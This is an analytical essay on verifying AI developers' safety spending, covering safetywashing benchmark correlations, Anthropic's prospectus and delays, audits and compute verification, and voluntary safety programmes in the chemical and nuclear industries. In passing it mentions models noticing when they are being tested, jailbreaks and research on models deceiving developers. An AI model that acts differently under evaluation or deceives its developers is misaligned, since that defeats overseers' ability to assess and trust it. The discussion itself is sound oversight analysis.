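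Anthropic's reasoning makes the last problem harder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports the company's view that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, and calls this a paradox. Someone who accepts this view could count almost any spending on a better model as safety spending. The view has some basis, since researchers need advanced models to study their dangers, but it would also be very convenient for a company that cared only about building the best product.

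### When a safety score measures ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used model test scores to investigate how often models do better on safety benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, simply because they are more capable overall. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

They started with 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score was

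capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if reversed and about 0 if unrelated. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

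| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
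| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could have improved its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

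Calibration shows how much the choice of measure matters. A model is well calibrated if the answers it is 70% sure of are right 70% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always 90% sure. Both have a calibration error of 0. But on the Brier score, where lower is better, the first model gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, only because the second is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

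Developers sometimes report the less informative measure. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for citing a set of questions called BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric. The benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Scores on the disambiguated questions correlated with capability at 0.77.

A high correlation doesn't prove that models become safer as they become more capable without extra spending on safety. The companies with the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety, which would make both scores rise together. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because base models, which haven't yet had chat training, still showed correlations of 0.70 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on MT-Bench.

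Ren and colleagues went further and concluded that alignment theory, which reasons from large future risks to research problems, is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their correlations can't establish this, because a problem may be real even if nobody has designed a test that isolates it from general ability.

### What later studies found

Later studies suggest that safety depends partly on what each developer does. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models from different organisations differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. On tests of misalignment,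 the correlation was −0.45 for the first 21 models and −0.16 once the sample grew to 40, but the second estimate was too uncertain to show that the relationship had weakened.

Safety benchmarks also often disagree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety measures from Ren and colleagues' work and found that many had little correlation with each other, apart from three jailbreak tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but those meant to test the same safety property, such as refusing harmful requests, often did not. According to the study, this doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a property like bias may have several parts. The disagreement still gives a developer more room to publicise whichever safety score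 makes its model look safest.

### What a purely commercial developer would fund

The correlations help sort safety research, but they don't measure profit. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, a developer gets much of it without paying separately. Otherwise, somebody has to work on it, and customers may or may not pay for that work. Jailbreak resistance was negatively correlated with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, but a bank may still insist on it.

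*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) assessed companies' incentives to do various kinds of safety research, partly because companies don't publish all their research. It notes that publishing research on the inner workings of models raises few problems, while some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. It also allows that the values of staff or leaders may lead a company to do more than its incentives suggest, which is the extra work outsiders are looking for.

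The judgements in this table are rough, and a new law or scandal could change any of them.

| Safety work | Would a purely commercial developer fund it? |
|---|---|
| Training on human preferences; accuracy | Almost all of it, because it improves the product |
| Protecting weights | Up to the value of its own secrets |
| Resisting jailbreaks; reducing bias | As far as customers and lawyers demand |
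| Reducing sycophancy | Only some, because users may enjoy flattery |
| Removing knowledge useful for weapons | Little, unless it fears liability or a ban |
| Studying whether future models might deceive their developers | Very little until a failure embarrasses it |

Spending on work near the bottom of the table is the best evidence that a developer cares about safety. Controlling AI agents moved up the table after the break-ins of summer 2026, because customers and regulators had started asking about it. A developer that paid for that work in 2023 showed more about its motives than one that started in September 2026.

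### Warnings as advertising

Sceptics go further and say that warnings and restricted releases, such as that of Mythos, are a way of making money. They argue that the warnings advertise a model's power and help the developer push for strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. When Amodei proposed that the government should test frontier models and be able to block dangerous ones, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance and of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

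The charge that safety warnings are advertising is more convincing for some warnings than for others. A warning that a model finds security holes experts missed will interest customers. But Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus that models may notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times. That is unlikely to reassure a bank. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, told Reuters that companies going public in the dotcom boom could promise "big, safe growth", which an AI company can't easily do while warning of disaster. Legal caution explains some of the frankness in a prospectus, but Amodei was issuing similar warnings long before the company prepared to go public.

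The charge about competition also has some merit. If compulsory testing cost $20 million for each model, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of that on testing one model. Amodei's proposal covered testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and few new companies have specialists in all four.

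However, a law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, and Amodei's proposal would let the government block or reverse Anthropic's own releases. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist who examined the prospectus sceptically in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the regulation big AI companies have proposed amounts to self-regulation.

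Both complaints can be true of the same law if it demands a lot of expensive paperwork but rarely stops a release. Large companies would benefit twice, because they could afford the paperwork and would still be free to release their models. A developer shows more care by supporting a rule that would probably have delayed one of its own recent models. Even then, it gives up almost nothing by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass.

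### Why a profitable measure may last

A commercial motive can make a safety measure more dependable. OpenAI's executives could refuse computing power to the Superalignment team when chips were short, because doing so would not hurt sales for years, if ever. But no sensible executive would switch off the security protecting a model's weights to free a few chips, because a thief could then take the company's main asset.

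Whether a safety measure makes money matters most when a company changes hands or comes under pressure. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and Hiltzik points out that outside shareholders can do nothing if the founders' judgement fails. He recalls that Google's founders also went public with a motto, "Don't be evil", which he thinks gave way to commercial impulses. Even a new chief executive who cared only about profit would keep a safety measure that makes money.

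But a developer with only a commercial motive will stop at the most profitable level of safety, even if a little more would prevent a great deal of harm to other people. It will also drop safety measures that stop being profitable. If buyers stop paying extra for a safer model and the return on the measure that cost 10 falls from 12 to 8, a developer that keeps the measure provides evidence of care that its earlier spending did not.

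A government could raise the return to 12 again, for example by buying only from developers that adopt the measure. That would be good policy if the measure prevents serious harm. Careless developers would adopt it too, so outsiders would find it harder to tell them from careful ones, but more models would have the protection.

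## How outsiders can check what a measure cost

Nobody can work out the net cost of a safety measure without knowing what the developer spent on it, and developers rarely publish that. A cost that outsiders can't see gives them no reason to trust the developer, so even a careful developer has no reason to pay it as a signal, though it may pay for the sake of safety. Careless developers can also exaggerate what they spent, so a high reported cost doesn't reliably distinguish them from careful ones.

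In the earlier example, a measure costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 6, and being believed is worth 4 to either. If outsiders can't tell whether a developer took the measure, the careless one can announce it, do nothing and collect the 4. Now suppose outsiders have a chance q of exposing a false announcement, and an exposed developer doesn't get the 4 and loses 10. A false announcement is then worth 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q, which is negative once q is above about 29%. So checks can deter lying even if they miss most false announcements. But if an exposed developer loses only 1, because the announcement was vague and the scandal is small, q has to be above 80%.

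### Three unknowns

To check a claimed sacrifice, outsiders need to know how much the developer spent, what it counted as safety and what it would have done otherwise. An invoice can show the amount spent. What counts as safety is a matter of judgement, and that judgement can change the estimated sacrifice more than any accounting error. This table uses invented figures for a developer with a total budget of 100.

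| Work | Cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying whether models deceive their developers | 4 | Counts | Counts |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 3 | Counts | Counts |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | 8 | | Counts |
| Watching for misuse by customers | 5 | | Counts |
| Protecting model weights | 10 | | Counts |
| Training on human preferences | 12 | | Counts |
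| Everything else | 58 | | |
| **Share spent on safety** | | **7%** | **42%** |

Both percentages are accurate. A developer could also report 7% one year and 20% the next by starting to count refusal training and misuse monitoring, without spending more.

Outsiders will find it hardest to establish what the developer would have done otherwise, because no record of it exists. If a purely commercial developer would have spent 34 of the 42 anyway, the sacrifice is 8, and the broad figure is about five times too high. Outsiders can estimate the 34 by looking at less safety-minded competitors or at the same company in earlier years. Internal papers written before the decision would be better evidence, if they show which options the managers considered and what they expected each to earn.

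### What the usual evidence shows

Company statements are the most common evidence. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders can check some of the dates but not the lead, which depends on what rivals had in their own laboratories that spring.

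Longer documents don't prevent developers from leaving things out. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report need not be complete.

A number is more useful to outsiders than an adjective because employees who know it is false can contradict it. Anthropic's most specific figure is that 6% of its research computing power went to safety in its sample week in July. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety's share of the computing power for AI-driven research was 12% that week. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different totals, but a company that wanted to look careful would quote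 the 12%.

Headcounts are easier to picture than chip-hours. The latest come from Anthropic, which reported moving about 150 product engineers in the summer and more than 100 technical staff in November. These figures show that managers gave up those people's other work, at least for a while. They are a poor guide to the size of the whole effort, since a hundred extra people would double a team of 100 but add only a tenth to a team of 1,000. Counting by job title can also overstate or understate safety work, because an engineer on a "trust" team may work on billing fraud, and one on a training team may be removing dangerous data.

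Other researchers can judge the quality of published work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Such a count gives the same weight to a paper that took two people a month and one that used thousands of chips. It also leaves out results that a company shares privately with rivals or keeps secret because they are dangerous. A company can raise its count by splitting one project into three papers.

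The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest grade, a C+. Because every company gets the same questions, outsiders can compare companies more easily and see which ones refuse to answer. But the institute has no access to the companies' accounts. OpenAI's answer that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model is fairly safe to believe, because the testers would know if it were false. No outsider could contradict a false answer about the share of chips that goes to safety. The grades also cover much more than spending, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a whistleblower policy, which takes little more than some lawyers' time.

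Leaks can reveal what a company would never publish. Without them, outsiders would not have learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team received far less than the promised 20% of compute, or that a later estimate put its share at 1 to 2%. However, leakers may be angry with the company, and they usually know only one part of it well. The absence of leaks is only mildly reassuring. If the probability of a shortfall starts at 50% and half of all shortfalls leak, hearing nothing lowers it to 33%.

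Outside audits should be the best evidence of what a measure cost, but so far they have measured other things. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and measured how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. No auditor has yet published a comparable estimate of what a frontier developer spends on safety.

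### What Anthropic risked by misleading investors

Anthropic had much more to lose from a false statement in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration statement if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks handling the sale can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. A deliberate falsehood can be a crime.

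Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering. If the exposure of a false safety claim pushed the shares 5% below the offering price, buyers could seek about $4 billion, which is 4,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A careless developer therefore has a strong reason not to invent a safety budget in a prospectus, even if it would invent one in a blog post.

Anthropic could leave its safety budget out of its prospectus, because the law doesn't specifically require a company to say what it spends on safety. Courts also rarely penalise general claims about being responsible. Anthropic hedged its biggest promise, telling investors "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as the Los Angeles Times reports. It also states on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy, and that the preliminary version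 "is not complete and may be changed".

The law also encourages companies to disclose many risks. Investors can sue over an omitted risk but hardly over an extra one, so lawyers add warnings freely. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that risk factors take up about 30% of the filing. One of them, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, is that Anthropic's precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way. That warning would be true of almost any developer, and Anthropic gave up nothing by including it. The statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by more than a month is much better evidence, because it describes something that either happened or didn't.

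### What the prospectus counts

The prospectus reports Anthropic's overall finances in detail. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides that spending into $2.38 billion for serving customers, an estimated $640 million at most for free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

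That breakdown doesn't list safety, and the draft Reuters saw in September had no figure for it either. In the public version, Anthropic's main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety researchers and their chips presumably fall mostly under research and development, alongside the people and chips that make models more capable. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers.

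Outsiders can roughly estimate safety spending by combining the prospectus with Anthropic's 6% figure. If 6% of the $5.93 billion went to safety, that was about $360 million in six months, excluding salaries, or 4% of the whole computing bill and about 2% of revenue. This assumes that one week in July was typical of the previous six months and that the 6% covers the same work as the $5.93 billion. If Anthropic left its largest training runs out of the 6% calculation, and those runs made up half of the $5.93 billion, the estimate falls to about $180 million. The best public evidence leaves the figure uncertain by at least a factor of two, and doesn't show how much of it a purely commercial developer would have spent.

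Even Anthropic's written contracts for computing power produce very different totals.

| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by the end of June 2026, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| At least $417 billion | Payments for chips and servers committed since late 2025 | Yeni Şafak |
| At least $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the September draft | The Indian Express |
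| $782 billion to $807 billion | All the named deals, including upper limits, estimates and contracts Anthropic can cancel | Tom's Hardware |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because each total includes different things. Anthropic left its total blank in the October filing. Safety spending would leave even more choice about what to include, because no contract defines it.

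The filing helps outsiders estimate what it costs to delay a model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. That supports the company's claim that it loses money when a new model is late, although many customers would have kept paying for the older models in the meantime.

### Two accounts of slowing down

On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators even if other developers did not, but would limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry did the same. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the unilateral six-week delay.

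The two positions are compatible. Amodei uses "pacing the frontier" to mean slowing the advance of the most capable models long enough for safety research to catch up. A company can refuse to do that alone and still postpone one training run until its security is better. Anthropic disclosed such a postponement in the prospectus. An investor who had read only the prospectus might have expected Anthropic to stop there, but by the end of November it had also adopted its 14-day waiting period and was holding back some releases.

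Anthropic listed the delay as one risk among others for investors, but Amodei presented what may have been the same delay to Congress as proof of the company's principles. Tech Trenches describes this as "Same fact, two audiences". Anthropic had a reason to play down its sacrifices in the first document and to play them up in the second. The safest facts to rely on are the two that appear in both documents: pretraining of a frontier model started more than a month late, and protecting the weights was one purpose of the delay.

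The claims found only in the essay, such as the exact length of the delay and the work on alignment, have weaker legal backing. Anthropic's shares were trading by then, so investors could also sue over a false statement in the essay, but they would generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Neither document lets an outsider confirm when the training was originally due to start. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date before it slipped or will see the day pretraining begins. Its writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because lying in a prospectus is risky. That seems right to me, but it shows only that there was a delay, and outsiders would need the earlier schedule to measure how long it was.

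### What better checking would need

To check a developer's claim that it uses 5% of its computing power for safety, an auditor would first need a definition of safety work that the developer had not written alone and could not change between reports. The definition would probably work best as several categories, like the rows of the invented budget, so that people who disagree about whether refusal training counts could each add up the categories they accept.

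The auditor would also need logs that tie computing use to projects by recording which team ran each job, for what purpose, on how many chips and for how long. The total should match the computing bill that the company's accountants check, because a developer could otherwise inflate its safety share by leaving other work out of the logs. For example, if the bill covers 1,000 chip-hours but the logs show only 900, a claimed 50 chip-hours of safety work would appear to be 5.6% of the total instead of 5%.

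Labels in a log can be wrong, so auditors need access to the work behind them. They could check a random sample instead of inspecting every job. If a tenth of the chip-hours labelled as safety went to products, a random sample of 30 of those chip-hours would include at least one mislabelled one about 96% of the time. Recognising the mislabelled work is harder, because a run that makes a model both more honest and more useful has no single correct label. The auditor would have to record such a run as shared.

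The same logs could show whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day waiting period. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei mentions no log of which jobs used the model during those two weeks.

For delays, the developer could file its schedule with an outside body before deciding whether to wait. A confidential filing would keep the date from rivals. If that seemed too risky, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document that reveals nothing about its contents. When it later released the schedule, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the developer had not altered the dates. If Anthropic had done this in the summer, outsiders would know whether the October and November documents describe one delay or two.

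A developer could deliberately file a start date it expects to miss. Auditors can partly correct for this by checking how late its past training runs started. If its runs usually start three weeks late for ordinary reasons, only about three weeks of a six-week delay need another explanation. But a record of past runs takes years to build up, and a developer that trains one frontier model a year will have a very short one. Auditors should also ask when the chips were delivered.

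### Proposals for auditors and chip monitoring

Several recent proposals would give outsiders some of the information they need to check costs, though most aim to measure danger instead. Mathur reports that Amodei, in his November essay, asks Congress to require risk assessments before training or internal use, and testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the risk assessments but asks who would do them and who would decide what they must contain. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. If companies defined what counts as safety spending, a legally required safety budget could likewise satisfy the law without showing what they spend on safety.

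In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. These could include a claim about spending if the company made one. The proposed audits have four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The upper levels are not yet practical.

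Whether the law regulates models or companies also affects how easily outsiders can check costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, because rules that single out models by their characteristics soon go out of date. They don't propose audits of safety budgets, but a regulator with authority over the whole company would be better placed to ask for a budget, since it belongs to the company rather than to any one model.

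Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the harm its products do to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance shareholders' interests against wider ones, and he argues that its existing disclosures in that role describe effort rather than results. The same objection applies to judging developers by their budgets, because a large budget can fund research that prevents nothing. But outsiders who want to judge a developer's motives need to measure its effort, and Anthropic doesn't report its effort in a form they can check.

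Compute verification is meant to establish what chips are doing without relying on the developer's word. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They designed these methods for governments that don't trust one another, and they acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

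Such devices might show that a developer started a large training run in November rather than January, but they would be much less useful for checking a safety budget. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so that they can study how to detect deception, and the chip's activity then looks much like it does in any other training. Only the people who run the job know what it is for. Whistleblower protection would therefore be a useful supplement to the logs, because a developer that wanted to pass product work off as safety research would need the cooperation of the engineers who submit the jobs, and any of them could tell the auditor.

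## Costly voluntary safety in other hazardous industries

Better accounts would show what a developer had spent on safety, but not whether companies that spend more behave better afterwards. Older industries offer some evidence on that. Several adopted voluntary safety programmes after a disaster, and researchers have compared companies that joined with those that didn't. The chemical industry has the best data, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987.

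### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

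The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member therefore paid its dues and the wages of whoever ran the programme, an instalment cost that it could keep low without outsiders noticing. In what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", the association said it would expel persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone.

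King and Lenox tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other companies. They used government data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they worked out what a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility on the difference:

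relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

King and Lenox counted a company as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next. After allowing for size and other differences, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. It was not statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison estimates the effect of membership from only the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their data therefore give no sign that membership sped up the clean-up, and only weak evidence that membership slowed it.

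The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. Lenox gave his university's student newspaper a simpler explanation, crediting public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

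### Who joined

Large, well-known companies were more likely than others to join Responsible Care, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox think these dirtier firms joined so that, if they had an accident, they could point to the programme as evidence that they had not been negligent. Trust was worth more to them than to clean firms, and joining required little of them. An outsider who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong more often than right.

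King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Expelling members may help keep dirtier firms out of voluntary programmes. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, while a forestry programme that did expel members avoided this problem. With only four programmes, they could not rule out that other differences between the industries explained the result.

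The programme's effect is also hard to measure because companies chose whether to join. If members found pollution unusually hard to cut, they would have lagged behind non-members even if the programme had helped them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for circumstances that pushed a company towards joining without affecting the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow can then meet the programme's pollution code more cheaply, so it is more likely to join, but the clean-up does nothing to reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If Dow joins and the Louisiana plant then improves, the programme is a plausible cause.

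Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9%. The method assumes that engineers don't apply what they learn at a plant in one state to plants in another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on that assumption, but it remains the most doubtful step.

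### What outside certification added

The association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. If the lack of checks had been the main weakness, members' plants should then have started to improve faster than other plants.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The study measured the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) also found no statistically discernible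 effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

These results can't exclude a small benefit, but they suggest that audits alone may not fix a weak programme. An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) gives two possible explanations. First, the auditors checked that a company had a system for managing pollution and safety, but the standard set no emissions target. Second, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988, so the law already required much of what members promised.

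### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other companies. But after adjusting for the kind of company that joined, the researchers estimated that the programme reduced members' rate by 69%, to 1.32 from the 4.31 they would have had without it.

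This estimate calls for some caution because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level and implies that, without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as other companies. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be a fall of almost 30%.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between the accident and pollution results by what each improvement cost the companies. Preventing accidents saves on insurance and legal claims, and managers can do much of it by being more attentive. Cutting pollution requires investment in new equipment, and at the time no law restricted several of the chemicals. By the net-cost rule, members kept their promise to prevent accidents, which paid for itself, but did little to cut pollution, which had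 a net cost. An outsider who took their accident prevention as evidence of general care would have wrongly expected them to cut pollution too.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the grades, but INPO's president has traditionally read them out to the utilities' chief executives in a closed meeting.

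In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on well over a hundred interviews, Rees judged INPO a surprising success. The title comes from the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would harm the owners of all the others.

INPO membership itself was cheap. By 2010, the organization's budget was roughly $100 million a year, or about $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about that much in a day if its electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. The repairs, training and staff that inspectors demanded cost more, but nobody has a reliable total for those.

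A plant that did badly risked financial and regulatory consequences as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

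These pressures worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board condemning the company's management, and the top executives left within months.

Reactor operators' conduct improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. An increase of 30 percentage points is worth about $105 million a year to the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, again at $40 a megawatt-hour, so even a utility with no interest in safety would have wanted most of the improvement.

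It is much harder to say how much of it INPO caused. Government rules and enforcement also became stricter after the accident, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements against new plants with whatever safety culture the industry had. Rees's interviews can show how the pressure worked, but not what would have happened without it, and researchers have no non-members to compare because every operator joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this difficulty in other concentrated industries.

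Inspectors from INPO and the regulator also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO told outsiders almost nothing about which utilities were careful. When a campaign group sued to see its reports, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Supporters of this secrecy say that plant staff speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. The system therefore revealed little about utilities' motives. It did change their incentives considerably, much as penalties for breach make even a careless company keep its word.

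### ISO 14001 and its auditors

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, first published in 1996. A company that wants a certificate must set environmental goals, assign people to pursue them and check the results. It then hires an outside auditor, who certifies the facility if its management system meets the standard. Commonly cited estimates put the cost at about $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Outsiders can see the certificate but usually not the audit, and the standard doesn't limit how much a facility may pollute.

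Two political scientists, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, published two of the best-known studies in 2005. In one, covering about 3,700 American facilities, they found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. In the other, they found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Toffel (2006) reached the same conclusion using different methods. In a 2013 draft review of the research, Vidovic and colleagues rated Toffel's study and the second Potoski and Prakash study as the most systematic.

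Other results are less encouraging. Some early surveys found large benefits, but Vidovic and colleagues point out that the people reporting them were probably the managers who had chosen to seek certification. According to the same review, a 2005 study by King, Lenox and Terlaak found that certification had a weak negative effect on improvement in emissions. By their account, a buyer can learn from a certificate that a company has a management system, which is useful to know about a distant supplier, but can learn little about the company's pollution.

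The timing of certification also seems to matter. Vidovic and colleagues cite a study by Russo (2009) that found lower emissions at facilities that adopted the standard early. In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified, and after that a certificate was often just a condition of doing business. Companies that had paid for one before then had less to gain commercially, so their decision was better evidence that they cared about pollution.

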